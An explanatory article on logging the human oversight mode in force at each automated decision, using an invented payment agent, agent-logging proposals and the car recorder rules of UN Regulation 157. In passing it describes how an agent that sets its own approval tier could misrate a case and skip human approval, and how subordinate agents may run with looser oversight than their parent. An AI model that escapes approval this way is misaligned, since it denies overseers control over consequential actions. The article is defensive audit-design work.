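# Recording the oversight mode in force at each automated decision

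## What is an oversight mode, and why record it for every decision?

Software makes an *automated decision* when it selects an outcome and puts it into effect, such as when it pays an invoice, screens a job applicant, places an order on a stock exchange or steers a vehicle. The *oversight mode* is the arrangement that determines whether a person approves the decision, supervises it, or plays no part in it. For example, a company may let its software pay small bills without human involvement but require a clerk's approval for large ones.

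Most of these systems keep a *log*, a list to which the software adds a timestamped entry whenever an event of interest occurs. An *audit trail* is an ordered set of records complete enough for an outsider to reconstruct what a system did and on whose authority. The outsider also needs the *configuration*, meaning the versions and settings that shaped the decision, such as the model, rules, permissions and thresholds. Logs often omit human involvement. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that approvals are often missing or only weakly represented in the records of AI agents, which are systems in which a language model calls tools and acts on the results.

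### The three basic modes

*Per-decision approval* means the system cannot act until a person accepts that particular action. *Supervised operation* means the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. *Unattended operation* means the system acts without anyone approving or watching. In the literature, these modes are often called human in the loop, human on the loop and human out of the loop, respectively. The loop is the cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts.

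*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the loop metaphor to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without one. By 2012, writers on robotic weapons often used three categories. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, separated robots that fire only on a human command, those that fire under an operator who can override them, and those that fire without any human input. It also counted a weapon with an operator as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the operator was effectively out of the loop. The same test is useful for a payment system or a train, because a person who cannot see a decision in time, or has no way to stop it, is not supervising it.

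Terms such as "human in the loop" are imprecise. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) uses the phrase for people who give feedback, check outputs, make decisions or label data, so a company could truthfully apply it to a system whose individual actions no person sees. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance but doesn't approve or watch individual decisions. If nobody else does either, those decisions are unattended.

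Approval of a plan is a harder case. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later step, such as a wrong account number. Plan approval is better treated as a *standing approval*, a permission given once that covers later actions of the same kind without a new request. The later steps are then supervised or unattended, depending on whether anyone is watching.

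DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the Department of Defense should drop the loop terms, partly because the label depends on which process one is describing. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver of the same car is in the loop if the process is driving, which includes steering and switching the system on, but on the loop if the process is keeping speed and distance, which the driver only monitors.

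This criticism seems right for labels on whole systems. It is much weaker when the label applies to one named decision, such as the braking at 14:02, because naming the decision already defines the loop. His further complaint, that the label sets no minimum quality of human involvement, still applies.

### One system, several modes

A single label for the whole system would not work, because many systems apply different modes to different kinds of action. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* announced an early agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf. The agent was to ask for approval before submitting an order or sending an email, require close supervision on sensitive sites such as email or financial services, and decline some tasks, including banking transactions.

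*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) sets out a stricter design. The agent looks up and summarises information on its own. An analyst countersigns actions of medium impact, and a named person must approve and justify anything severe or hard to reverse. The agent itself assigns each action to a tier, based on the type of action, how reversible it is, the severity of the finding and the agent's confidence in that finding. It writes the tier and its reasons to the audit log. An investigator would want to know that software set the oversight mode.

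The boundary between modes can also move during operation. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a purchasing system in which an agent places routine reorders alone, while contracts beyond its limit go to the procurement director. The coordinating software checks the audit trail and can lower the limit if it finds signs of rising risk. A purchase that needed no approval on Monday may then need it on Tuesday, even though no one has changed a setting.

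### Prescribed, configured and in force

A policy *prescribes* an oversight mode, and someone then *configures* a mode in the software, but the two may differ. The *mode in force* is the one that actually governed the decision, and it may differ from both.

The prescribed and configured modes differ when, for example, a company's policy requires a clerk to approve every payment above €10,000, but an administrator facing a backlog sets the software's threshold to €50,000. The configured mode can also differ from the mode in force. If the settings specify supervised operation and the only supervisor is at lunch, the software runs as before but its decisions are unattended.

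*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) uses a constructed teaching example to show how the mode in force can differ from the policy. A firm claims that a person approves every external email. Its policy says that each external email with an attachment needs a permission naming the recipient and the attachment, which a signed-in person must approve on a separate authorization server. The configuration includes an approval step. The agent sends a document to a press address after a user confirms in the chat window, but the server holds no permission covering that email. Somebody may well have clicked "yes", but if the server's log is complete, the approval the policy required did not happen.

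If the mode in force differs from the one the policy prescribes, either someone configured a different mode or the configured mode was not in force when the decision was made, or both. The repair depends on which happened, so an investigator needs evidence of the prescribed mode, the configured mode and the mode in force. Zhao and colleagues similarly point out that an agent's configuration shows only what it could do, so establishing what it did takes a record of the run.

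### The same wrong payment, three times

Take an invented wholesaler that uses an agent to pay its suppliers. One supplier sends invoice 7731 twice, the second time as 7731-B, and the agent pays it twice. For the second payment the log gains this entry:

`2026-05-14 10:02:11 | payables-agent | pay | Halden Supplies | invoice 7731-B | EUR 48,200.00 | completed`

Suppose first that the system ran under per-decision approval, and a clerk saw the payment on a screen and accepted it. The investigators will ask what the screen displayed, whether it showed the earlier payment to Halden, and how many other requests the clerk handled that morning. They need to talk to the clerk, whoever designed the screen, and the manager who set the workload. The clerk may or may not be at fault, and the remedy might be a duplicate warning or fewer requests per clerk. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues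 that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and that the law should assign responsibility according to the arrangement and avoid making the person a scapegoat.

If the payment was made under supervised operation, nobody accepted it, but a supervisor had a live list of payments and a stop button. The first question is whether the button could have worked, which it could not if the bank executes transfers within a second. It also matters who was on shift, whether the list was updating, and how many agents that person was watching. A holding period before money leaves the account is a sensible remedy here, but it would do little good in the unattended case because nobody would be there to stop the payment.

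If the payment was unattended, interviewing the clerk would waste time, and a reprimand would be unfair. Investigators would instead turn to the people who decided that the agent could pay €48,200 alone: the finance director who accepted the risk, the engineer who set the threshold, and perhaps the vendor who tested the duplicate check. Those people might lower the threshold or suspend the agent until the check works.

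In all three versions, the wholesaler asks Halden for its money back and the log entry is identical. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues by construction that no procedure can determine from a bare action log whether a human was able to intervene. That depends on whether someone had the authority and enough time to do so at the moment of the decision, and the log records neither. The paper also proposes an experiment with expert panels, but it reports no results yet and the argument does not depend on them.

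According to the trade publication TechTarget, an ordinary audit trail can show whether an action was approved. But adding an "approved" field to the wholesaler's log would do little to clarify how the payment was approved. It could mean that a clerk clicked a button, that the payment passed a rule, or that a standing approval from the previous year covered it.

### Why investigators usually cannot work out the mode later

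Timestamps can sometimes rule out human review before a payment. If an agent paid an invoice 200 milliseconds after it arrived, no clerk read it first. A gap of four minutes proves very little, since it could reflect a careful review, a careless one or a slow queue.

The next place to look is the system's settings, but many systems store only the current value of a threshold. A firm that has just paid €48,200 by mistake has good reason to change its threshold immediately, and doing so destroys the evidence unless someone has kept the old value. Where software adjusts the limit, as in the purchasing system above, there may also be no administrator to ask.

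People also change modes in the middle of a task. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on a study in which Anthropic examined millions of interactions with its models, including some through its coding agent, Claude Code. Experienced users tended to stop approving each step and let the agent proceed automatically, yet they also interrupted it more often. A single session may therefore contain actions the user approved, actions the user watched, and actions taken while the user was away, and few people could sort them correctly a week later.

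That leaves policy documents, which describe what their authors intended, and those intentions may change over time. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners widely expected their organisations to start with a human in the loop and move towards a human on the loop. One of them, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. A policy that describes such a gradual change doesn't show which mode was in force when a particular decision was made.

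An investigator also can't infer much from a missing approval entry. Nian and colleagues note that a record may not distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that occurred but went unrecorded. They also prove that if checking a rule requires a certain field, and no relevant entry contains that field, the rule is undecidable from the record, however many other events the log holds. For the wholesaler, a rule that a person must approve payments above €10,000 would be undecidable for this reason, and more entries like the one for invoice 7731-B would not help.

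If each decision's own record includes the oversight mode, a lost entry affects only that decision. Logging only the changes of mode would take less data, but the investigator would have to work out each decision's mode from the last change before it. This can work while the list of changes is complete. If one entry is lost, however, the investigator will assign the wrong mode to every decision between the missing change and the next recorded one. Where the mode depends on the amount or the type of action, the investigator also needs the exact rule that applied when the decision was made.

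### What the record is for

Investigators can use the recorded mode to determine whether a person could have stopped the decision, and so where to look for the cause. Auditors can compare it with the mode that the policy or the law required. The record also links the decision to the people who approved it, supervised it or allowed it to go ahead unattended, so that they can be held accountable.

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability from *auditability*, meaning that a system produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for someone to check compliance and assign responsibility. Singapore convened an international scientific exchange on AI safety in May 2026, and the exchange's companion report on agents takes a similar view. It defines auditability as the principle that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both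 while the agent runs and afterwards. The report advises developers to log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including rejected plans, but it does not list the oversight mode. Separately, under human oversight, it describes agents that pause before consequential actions and resume only on an explicit, recorded decision. A record of those decisions would show which actions a person approved, but not which ran under supervision and which ran unattended.

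## What should the record of a single decision contain?

The wholesaler's one-line entry for invoice 7731-B records the action and its outcome. An investigator needs seven more items to establish the oversight mode and make use of it. The table lists all eight items, with the question each one answers and what a fuller record might contain if the payment was unattended.

| Field | Question it answers | Entry for the second Halden payment |
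|---|---|---|
| Action and outcome | What did the system do, and did it take effect? | Pay EUR 48,200.00 on invoice 7731-B; bank confirmed at 10:02:13 |
| Mode in force | What part did a person actually play? | Unattended |
| Setter of the mode | Who or what put that mode in place, and when? | Supervisor, by signing off at 09:40:00 |
| Mode required | What part should a person have played? | Per-decision approval, under payments policy version 7 |
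| Configuration | Which versions and settings shaped the decision? | Model, rule and permission versions; approval threshold of EUR 50,000 |
| Approver | Who accepted the action, and with what authority? | None |
| Material shown | What did the approver see before answering? | None |
| Override, timeout or default | Did anything interrupt or replace the normal course of the decision? | None |

The software should write "none", because a blank would be ambiguous. With this record, an investigator can see that the policy required an approval, that the payment went through without one because of the threshold, and that there is no clerk to interview.

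### Filling in the fields

The record should have separate entries for the action and the outcome, because software may propose something that never happens. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a design for checking and repairing workflows that AI systems generate, separates five things that such systems often run together: what the system observed, what it proposed, the decision to admit the proposal, the committed log entry, and the intended effect on the outside world. In its example, an airline cancels a flight and a planner proposes to undo the hotel booking, look for another flight and notify the traveller, but none of this has happened yet. Similarly, a payment log that reads "completed" as soon as the agent sends the instruction would be wrong if the bank then refused the transfer.

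Even a detailed format may have no field for the oversight mode in force. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) surveys more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions and proposes a new one, the Decision Event Schema. None of its ten compulsory fields records the oversight mode. The closest is a yes-or-no field for whether a human override occurred, where "override" can also mean an approval. The correct entry is "no" both when somebody watched the decision without objecting and when nobody watched it.

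A label alone is weak evidence because it omits authority and time, which Janssen argues intervention depends on. For a supervised payment, the wholesaler would record the supervisor's name and how long the payment was on the live list before it became irreversible. If that was under a second, an auditor can reject the label "supervised".

A person, a schedule, a rule, another agent, or an unchanged default may set the mode. When it was set matters as much as who or what set it, because the time affects what investigators will ask. They will want to ask a supervisor who switched the agent to unattended operation on the morning of the decision why she did so. If an administrator who has since left the company made the change eight months earlier, they will want to know why nobody reviewed the setting.

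The record should contain the required mode next to the mode in force. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026), a case study of software that coordinates several agents, similarly uses one field for the protocol expected and another for the protocol applied. This lets an auditor search a year of records for mismatches without first working out which policy applied on each day. However, the comparison is reliable only if the software's copy of the policy is accurate. If the administrator who raised the wholesaler's threshold had also edited the required mode to match, the two fields would agree. The entry should therefore cite the policy's version so that auditors can check it against the original.

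Solozobov's schema records the configuration as version numbers for rules and policies, plus a *hash* of the active settings, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the settings do. A hash can show that two decisions ran under identical settings, but nobody can recover a setting such as a €50,000 threshold from it, so the company must also keep the settings themselves. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a proposal from the software company JFrog for recording the work of coding agents, lets a record contain the text of a policy or a link to it. It also has separate fields for the model requested and the model that actually ran, which in its example is a particular dated version. Both model fields are optional, which seems a mistake. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a system for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, reports a gap if a log lacks the version information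 needed to reproduce a result.

The approver field should identify an individual. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a team that installed Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing applications built on language models. The team could then diagnose errors, but its logs identified only the client organisation, not the person overseeing the system. Identifying that person would have required changes to the login and logging systems and might have conflicted with data privacy. Solozobov's compromise is to store a pseudonym with the person's role and level of authorisation.

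That authorisation must also have been valid at the time. According to Janssen, a record can show this only if it establishes that someone had granted the authority, nobody had revoked it, and it covered the action and was in effect when used. The same applies to a standing approval. If one covered the payment, the approver field should cite it, with its author, date and limits.

Approvers are not always independent of the work they approve. In Kainan and Hershman's filled-in example, the same email address appears as the accountable owner and the reviewer. The record is accurate, and it would show a breach of any rule requiring a second person.

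The record should also include the time of the approval, so that readers can tell per-decision approval from approval after the event. *Traccia* (2026), a governance platform, attaches a reviewer's identity, verdict and comments to an automated decision, and describes this as a link to "the human who approved it". But its reviewers appear to work from traces of what the assistant has already done, which would not be per-decision approval. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), which compares agents that work on code, in company web browsers and on customer service, found that checkpoints appeared without any timing.

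The meaning of an answer can depend on what the approver saw. Suppose the agent asks which of two bank accounts to use for Halden, and the clerk types "the one ending 4410". She has chosen an account, but it isn't clear that she has authorised a payment. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), a protocol for labelling the steps in agents' traces, reports that a trace often contains nothing to separate a choice from an authorisation. It therefore gives both the same label, and warns that this label cannot establish explicit authorisation. *When Agents Act Unwatched* adds that agents hold permissions broader than the user's words. The record should keep the exact question, the options, the reply, and the permission the software derived from it.

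If a person overrides the system, the record needs both versions of the decision. Solozobov's schema requires the original output, the replacement, the time, the person and the reason. It also has an optional field for how long the person took to respond, but no field for what was on the screen.

### Stamping every record or logging only the changes

Software can include the mode in every decision record or log only changes of mode. Losing a logged change does far more damage than losing the mode from a single decision record.

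Suppose the wholesaler's agent makes four decisions a minute. Its supervisor leaves at 09:40 and returns at 10:05, so the agent runs unattended for 25 minutes and makes 100 decisions, including the second Halden payment at 10:02:11. With change events alone, the log needs only two entries. But if the 09:40 event goes missing, the investigator will assign supervised operation to all 100 decisions and look for a supervisor who failed to press the stop button. With stamps, a missing record removes the mode of only one decision.

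Losing the 10:05 event would be worse. If the next change is at 17:30, when the supervisor goes home, the investigator will treat 1,780 supervised decisions as unattended.

Recording the old mode as well as the new one in each change event gives some protection against missing events. The 10:05 event would read "from unattended to supervised". If the earlier events show that the agent was already supervised, the investigator knows that an event is missing, but not when the missing change took place. If the previous surviving event was at 08:00, the mode is in doubt for all 500 decisions since then.

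Clock errors are a smaller problem for this agent. If the mode switch and the agent run on different computers whose clocks differ by half a second, anyone matching decisions to change events may assign a decision made within that half-second to the wrong mode. With one decision every 15 seconds, the chance is 1 in 30 at each boundary, or about 1 in 15 for the whole episode. A system making 200 decisions a second would misplace about 100 at each boundary, as many as the wholesaler misattributes by losing the 09:40 event. A stamp avoids the problem if the software reads the mode and commits the action in a single step, because nobody has to compare two clocks.

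A stamp that records only the oversight mode doesn't show who set that mode. The stamp can also be out of date, because a program may read the mode once when it starts and keep stamping that value on its records long after the setting has changed.

Keeping both designs exposes these faults because an auditor can work out each decision's mode from the events and compare it with the stamp. If the stamps switch to "unattended" at 09:40 and no event explains it, an event is probably missing, and the auditor can date it to within about 15 seconds from the first changed stamp. If the event is there but one program's stamps stay at "supervised", that program probably had an out-of-date copy of the setting and may have acted on the wrong mode as well as recorded it. A single mismatched record right at a mode change suggests a clock error.

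The extra storage is tiny. At four decisions a minute the agent makes 5,760 a day, so a 20-byte stamp adds about 115 kilobytes.

The two designs can agree and both be wrong, because they will still record "supervised" if the supervisor goes to lunch without changing the setting. To catch this, the software needs some independent sign of the supervisor's presence, such as an active session on the monitoring screen.

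### When the mode changes before the action

An agent proposes a payment, someone or something approves it, and the system executes it. The mode can change between any of these steps.

Suppose this time that the wholesaler's agent normally runs under per-decision approval. A clerk approves a payment at 09:39, the mode changes to unattended at 09:40, and the payment leaves at 09:41. If the software stamps the mode at execution, the record will read "unattended", even though a person approved the payment. At 10:04, the agent proposes and clears another payment by itself. Per-decision approval resumes at 10:05, and the payment leaves the queue at 10:06. Its record will read "per-decision approval", although nobody approved the payment.

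The record should give the mode at each step. The mode in force is the one that applied when the action passed its last check. Recording only the mode at the proposal would be correct for both of these payments but wrong for others, such as one that the agent proposes while unattended but a clerk has to approve after the switch.

Fernandez (2026), in *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority*, argues that permission should not carry over from one step to the next. In his example, an agent has authority to make a transfer when the system checks the recipient's account, but someone flags the account before the money leaves. His design works out the agent's authority again immediately before each action. If that check included the current oversight mode, the 10:06 payment would stop and wait for a clerk.

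Fernandez also offers a proof that a system which never repeats the check will eventually act without valid authority. The proof assumes that the relevant facts change between the check and the action, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how often it happens. That possibility is enough to justify recording the times of both the check and the action.

### When one agent starts another

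An agent may hand part of its task to a subordinate agent, which might not inherit its oversight mode. Suppose a clerk approves the main agent's request to reconcile Halden's account. The main agent starts a subordinate that runs unattended by default, and the subordinate pays an invoice it finds along the way. The main agent's log shows an approved action, and the subordinate's log shows an unattended one. Both logs are accurate, but an investigator who reads only the main agent's log will think the clerk approved the payment.

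Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose that a subordinate's authority must never exceed its parent's, and that the chain of delegation must remain observable. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* similarly lets later components receive a narrower version of the object that holds an agent's permissions, but never a broader one. Applied to oversight, the rule would let a subordinate run under closer supervision than its parent, but not looser.

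The mode may also change while the subordinate is working. In the cybersecurity design, the permissions object stays fixed for the whole workflow. If the oversight mode were part of such an object, a subordinate that started at 10:04 would still be unattended at 10:06, after its parent had returned to per-decision approval. So each subordinate's record should give its own mode, how it got that mode (inheritance, default or explicit setting), and the parent decision that started it.

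Ordinary logs often lack that last link. Sharma and Shah point out that a trace can contain every call and still not show which actions took place under which delegation. Kainan and Hershman's format has a field for the parent session, but it is optional. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when several agents are involved, no single log records the complete decision. It suggests a protocol for linking the agents' traces but leaves the formal specification to future work.

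### When nobody answers

An approval request may reach a clerk who is in a meeting. The software can then keep waiting, cancel the action, ask someone else, or go ahead without approval. If it goes ahead, the decision is unattended, even though the configuration calls for per-decision approval. The record should include when the software sent the request and to whom, the deadline, what happened at the deadline, and who chose that default.

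Cancellation is easy to record wrongly. Fernandez distinguishes a *denial*, where the system can establish that an action lacks authority, from a *halt*, where it cannot establish whether the action has authority. He is describing missing or uncertain information, but an unanswered request also fits well as a halt, because the clerk has neither accepted nor refused it. For example, a clerk might receive 40 requests, approve 30, and never see the other 10. If the software logs those 10 as denials, the clerk will appear to have turned down a quarter of the requests, and an auditor may take this as evidence of careful review.

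Solozobov's schema has no good value for a request that expires without an answer. Its override types are approval, rejection, modification, escalation and deferral. "Deferral" comes closest, but it implies that somebody decided to wait. A separate value such as "expired without answer" would be better.

### Recording the relationship between person and system

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, starts from the exchange between person and system. It argues that where people and AI systems work together, the usual system-level logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors do not meet this requirement. In the paper's view, many serious failures come from confusion about who has which role, what one side has delegated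 to the other, and whether anyone exercised oversight.

Its proposed schema records *authority transitions*, the points where authority passes between person and system, and *oversight checkpoints*. It also records signs that the person and system understand each other, and their attempts to repair misunderstandings. Two further items are not among the eight fields above.

The record should include the system's declared role and its observed role, so that the two can be compared. For example, an employer may declare that its hiring software only advises recruiters, while the recruiters reject everyone the software ranks low without opening an application. Each record would show a recruiter's approval, and the mismatch would appear only across many decisions. The observed role is therefore awkward to log, because someone has to infer it from the evidence. The record should name who made that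 inference and which decisions they based it on.

The other field is *final decision ownership*. The approver field is empty for an unattended decision, but someone still accepted the risk of letting the system act alone. At the wholesaler, that was the finance director. Kainan and Hershman require a similar field for the user accountable for the work.

The paper illustrates its schema with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a public case about an airline's chatbot. The case is a sensible choice because a company chatbot that deals with customers naturally raises questions of authority and ownership. But applying the schema to a case whose outcome is already known can show only which events the schema would have captured, not whether software could fill in the fields reliably or whether investigators would reach better conclusions with them.

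### Recording why a decision went to a person

*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* focuses on how the system chose the level of approval. The agent assigns each action to one of three approval tiers and logs its reasons. In the paper's worked example, the agent examines a suspicious email and concludes that someone is probably impersonating a client to request a transfer of €184,000. It rates the severity as medium and its confidence as 0.71. It recommends holding the payment and drafting a notice to the regulator, both reversible actions. This combination puts the case in the middle tier, so the workflow stops until an analyst countersigns.

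The record includes the required tier, the severity, the confidence, references to the evidence, and the model's version. The log holds the human's decision as a separate event, so an auditor can check whether the tier's required countersignature arrived. A later correction goes in as a new event that refers to the original, which stays in place.

However, the logged reasons include the agent's own estimates. If the agent had wrongly rated the email as harmless with high confidence, it could have sent the case to the lowest tier, which requires no human approval, and the log would contain a consistent explanation. An auditor should therefore sample cases from the lowest tier and grade them independently.

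The paper proposes a test for this kind of error, but the test has not yet been run. Evaluators would compare the tier the agent chose in each prepared scenario with the correct one. The design would pass if it scored at least 0.9 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each tier equal weight.

Most of the other proposals are also untested. Kainan and Hershman describe the parts of their system but do not report running it. Sharma and Shah present a research proposal and make no performance claims. Solozobov has published a machine-readable schema with tools for validating records, but his performance figures are estimates, and a benchmark is still to come.

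Two of the sources draw on more practical experience, and both report gaps. The reference implementation in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* can link a completed task to the exact evidence used to verify it, but its trace doesn't yet include model identifiers. The team in *Engaged AI Governance* has working logs, but they don't identify individual overseers. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that even basic fields take real engineering work to fill.

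### What full records cost

Keeping a full record of every decision would take little storage or processing for the wholesaler. Solozobov estimates that a full record takes 5 to 20 kilobytes, compared with 200 to 500 bytes for a minimal one. At four decisions a minute, even 20-kilobyte records would take up only about 115 megabytes a day, or 42 gigabytes a year. His most pessimistic estimate is that three full records a second can be written to a tamper-evident log, and the wholesaler needs to write only one every 15 seconds.

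The objection is much stronger for fast systems. At 10,000 decisions a second, 20-kilobyte records would take up about 17 terabytes a day, while 500-byte records would take up 432 gigabytes. Solozobov considers full capture infeasible for systems that decide every few microseconds.

He therefore proposes three levels of detail. Every decision gets a minimal record. If a decision crosses a risk threshold, the record also includes its context and a short account of the logic. High-stakes or anomalous decisions get a full record. Each record includes its level, so an auditor can tell whether details were left out by design.

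A system that keeps full records only for risky decisions usually has to identify them in advance, and the mistakes it fails to recognise are often the ones investigators most need to understand. The wholesaler's agent paid invoice 7731-B because nothing about it looked unusual, so the payment might well have received only a minimal record.

*Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, sets the level of logging for each use case. Fully autonomous systems and high-risk transactions get a comprehensive audit trail. Low-stakes applications may rely on human oversight instead, keeping only basic security logs and a document explaining the reduced logging, because the risk of leaking data can outweigh the value of detailed records.

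This makes sense for a programmer's assistant whose code a colleague always reviews. But it leaves the company with little evidence that the human oversight used to justify minimal logging took place. It also works badly for systems that change modes. If the wholesaler chose minimal logging because a supervisor was watching, that choice would still apply at 09:41, when nobody was watching. Logging should increase automatically when a supervisor leaves.

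Another way to save money is to keep full records for only a random sample of decisions. This works well for estimating rates, such as the share of payments that a person approved, but poorly for explaining a particular decision. With a 1% sample, the second Halden payment has a 99% chance of having no full record. There is also a 37% chance that the sample misses all 100 unattended decisions, which would leave no record of the episode unless the change events survived.

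Fernandez accepts sampling only if the system logs every halt and every transition between executing and halting, and if the sample still lets someone reconstruct the basis of the system's authority at any moment. *ComplianceAtlas* treats sampling alone as a compliance gap.

A fast system can record the mode in force, the required mode, the setter, the approver and the version numbers for every decision, because these are short codes that would fit in a few hundred bytes. It can sample the rest of the record, which is much larger and consists mostly of the inputs and the reasoning. FINOS notes that generating and storing an agent's reasoning adds considerably to the cost, and that some model providers hide part of it.

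Recording what the approver saw takes more space, but the total is limited by how quickly a person can approve requests. A clerk who handles one request a minute for eight hours makes 480 decisions. Even with a one-megabyte screenshot in each record, that is less than half a gigabyte a day, however many decisions the system makes without her.

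## How do cars, trains and aircraft record who was in control?

When a car can drive itself for part of a journey, anyone investigating a crash has to find out whether the person or the software was driving. The *data storage system for automated driving* (DSSAD) records this by logging when the automation takes over, when it prompts the driver to take back control, and when the driver does so.

UN Regulation 157, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires a DSSAD in every vehicle with an *automated lane keeping system*. Such a system steers, brakes and accelerates on roads that separate opposing traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register. Later amendments extended it to cover lane changes.

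While the system is driving, the driver may use the car's screens for other activities. The driver must be able to take over when asked but doesn't have to watch the road, so this mode is closer to unattended than to supervised operation.

A car's automated driving system can start only if its recorder is working. If the recorder fails during a journey, the car must prompt the driver to take over. A payment agent built on the same principle would go back to requiring a clerk's approval whenever its log failed.

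### What the recorder logs

The regulation lists the events that the DSSAD must record and, for some of them, the possible causes.

| Event | What the entry distinguishes |
|---|---|
| Activation | The system started driving |
| Deactivation | The driver used the off switch, overrode the steering, or braked or accelerated while holding the wheel |
| Transition demand, a request that the driver take over | Planned event, unplanned event, driver unavailable, driver out of the seat or unbelted, system failure, or the driver's use of the brake, accelerator or indicator |
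| Driver input reduced or suppressed | The system limited what the driver's action could do |
| Emergency manoeuvre | Start and end |
| Minimum-risk manoeuvre, an automatic stop | The system began the stop |
| Collision | A detected collision, or a signal that triggered the crash recorder |
| Severe failure | A fault in the lane keeping system or in the vehicle |
| Lane change or intentional lane crossing | Start and end, and for a lane change also its abandonment |

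Each entry contains the event, its cause where relevant, the date, and the time to the nearest second, accurate to within one second. If two events have the same timestamp, the record must still show which came first. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version that was present. The regulation doesn't require the driver's name, so if a couple share a car, the recorder can show that a person took over but not which of them did.

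The causes matter because a driver can intervene without taking over. If a driver presses the brake harder than the system is braking, with both hands off the wheel, the driver controls the braking while the system continues to steer. The car must then ask the driver to take over, and the recorder logs braking as the reason for the request. If the driver brakes while holding the wheel, the system switches off and the recorder logs a deactivation. A log that recorded only "driver braked" would not distinguish these cases.

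The system may also weaken or ignore a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. If the log doesn't record this, an investigator who sees that the driver turned the wheel might wrongly conclude that the car went where the driver steered it.

UNECE doesn't fix the recorder's storage capacity, but the manufacturer must document it. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. According to a footnote, the working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) was considering a figure of 2,500 timestamps, equivalent to about six months of use, or nearly 14 entries a day. A journey with one activation, one transition demand and one deactivation produces three entries, so the memory would last six months for someone making four such journeys a day. A car that produced 40 entries a day would begin overwriting them after about two months, perhaps before an insurer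 had asked for them.

### A handover, second by second

Suppose a car is driving itself at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, when its sensors detect unexpected roadworks ahead.

At 14:02:00 the system prompts the driver to take over, and the recorder logs a transition demand caused by an unplanned event. Any film the driver was watching on the car's display stops, and the system continues to drive.

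By 14:02:04 the car must have escalated the warning, which must now include something the driver can feel, such as a vibration. The regulation doesn't require the car to record the escalation.

At 14:02:07, seven seconds after the system asked the driver to take over, the driver takes hold of the wheel and looks at the road. The system detects both actions and switches off, and the recorder logs a deactivation. The software controlled the car for the 210 metres it travelled after the request. An investigator who treated the request as the handover would blame the driver for what the software did in those seven seconds.

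If the driver doesn't respond, the car may begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre at 14:02:10, or sooner only if there is a severe failure. The recorder logs the manoeuvre. At the normal maximum deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the car takes another 7.5 seconds to stop, about 410 metres from where it first signalled the driver to take over. The system then switches off, and the driver cannot use it again until restarting the engine.

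The compulsory causes don't cover all of these endings. All four causes of deactivation are things the driver does, so none describes the system switching off after an automatic stop. There is also no separate cause for a driver who calmly takes the wheel when asked. The nearest, "override on steering control", might also describe a driver who wrenched the wheel to avoid a lorry. Manufacturers may record more than the minimum, and they should do so for these endings.

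The recorder can also miss the period before a transition demand. The car monitors signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. It treats the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs have each shown availability within the last 30 seconds. It must then give a warning, and issue a transition demand if the warning continues for 15 seconds. A driver could therefore be asleep for 45 seconds, or 1,350 metres at this speed, before the recorder logged anything. The entry would give driver unavailability as the cause, but an investigator should not assume the driver was available until then.

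One-second timestamps are precise enough to show the order of events in a handover, but not how long the driver had to react. If the entries show a deactivation at 14:02:07 and a collision at 14:02:08, the real gap could be anything from a few hundredths of a second to almost two seconds. A driver with a few hundredths of a second had no chance to avoid the collision, but one with almost two seconds might have had time to brake.

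### Why an ordinary crash recorder isn't enough

Many cars also have an *event data recorder*, which stores measurements such as speed and braking from the few seconds around a crash. UN Regulation 160, which governs these recorders, leaves out the date, time, location and any information about the driver. The aim is to understand how crashes and injuries happen.

An event data recorder might show that a car braked hard 1.5 seconds before impact. The Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) is needed to show whether a person or the software was in control at that moment. It also keeps entries for journeys without a crash, so it can help settle a dispute about a speeding offence.

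Regulation 157 lets investigators read the DSSAD's data alongside the crash recorder's. When something triggers the crash recorder, they must be able to retrieve the DSSAD's events and their causes from at least the preceding 30 seconds. If national law requires it, the retrieved data must show the interval between each event and the trigger instead of the date and time, which protects the owner's privacy while preserving the order of events.

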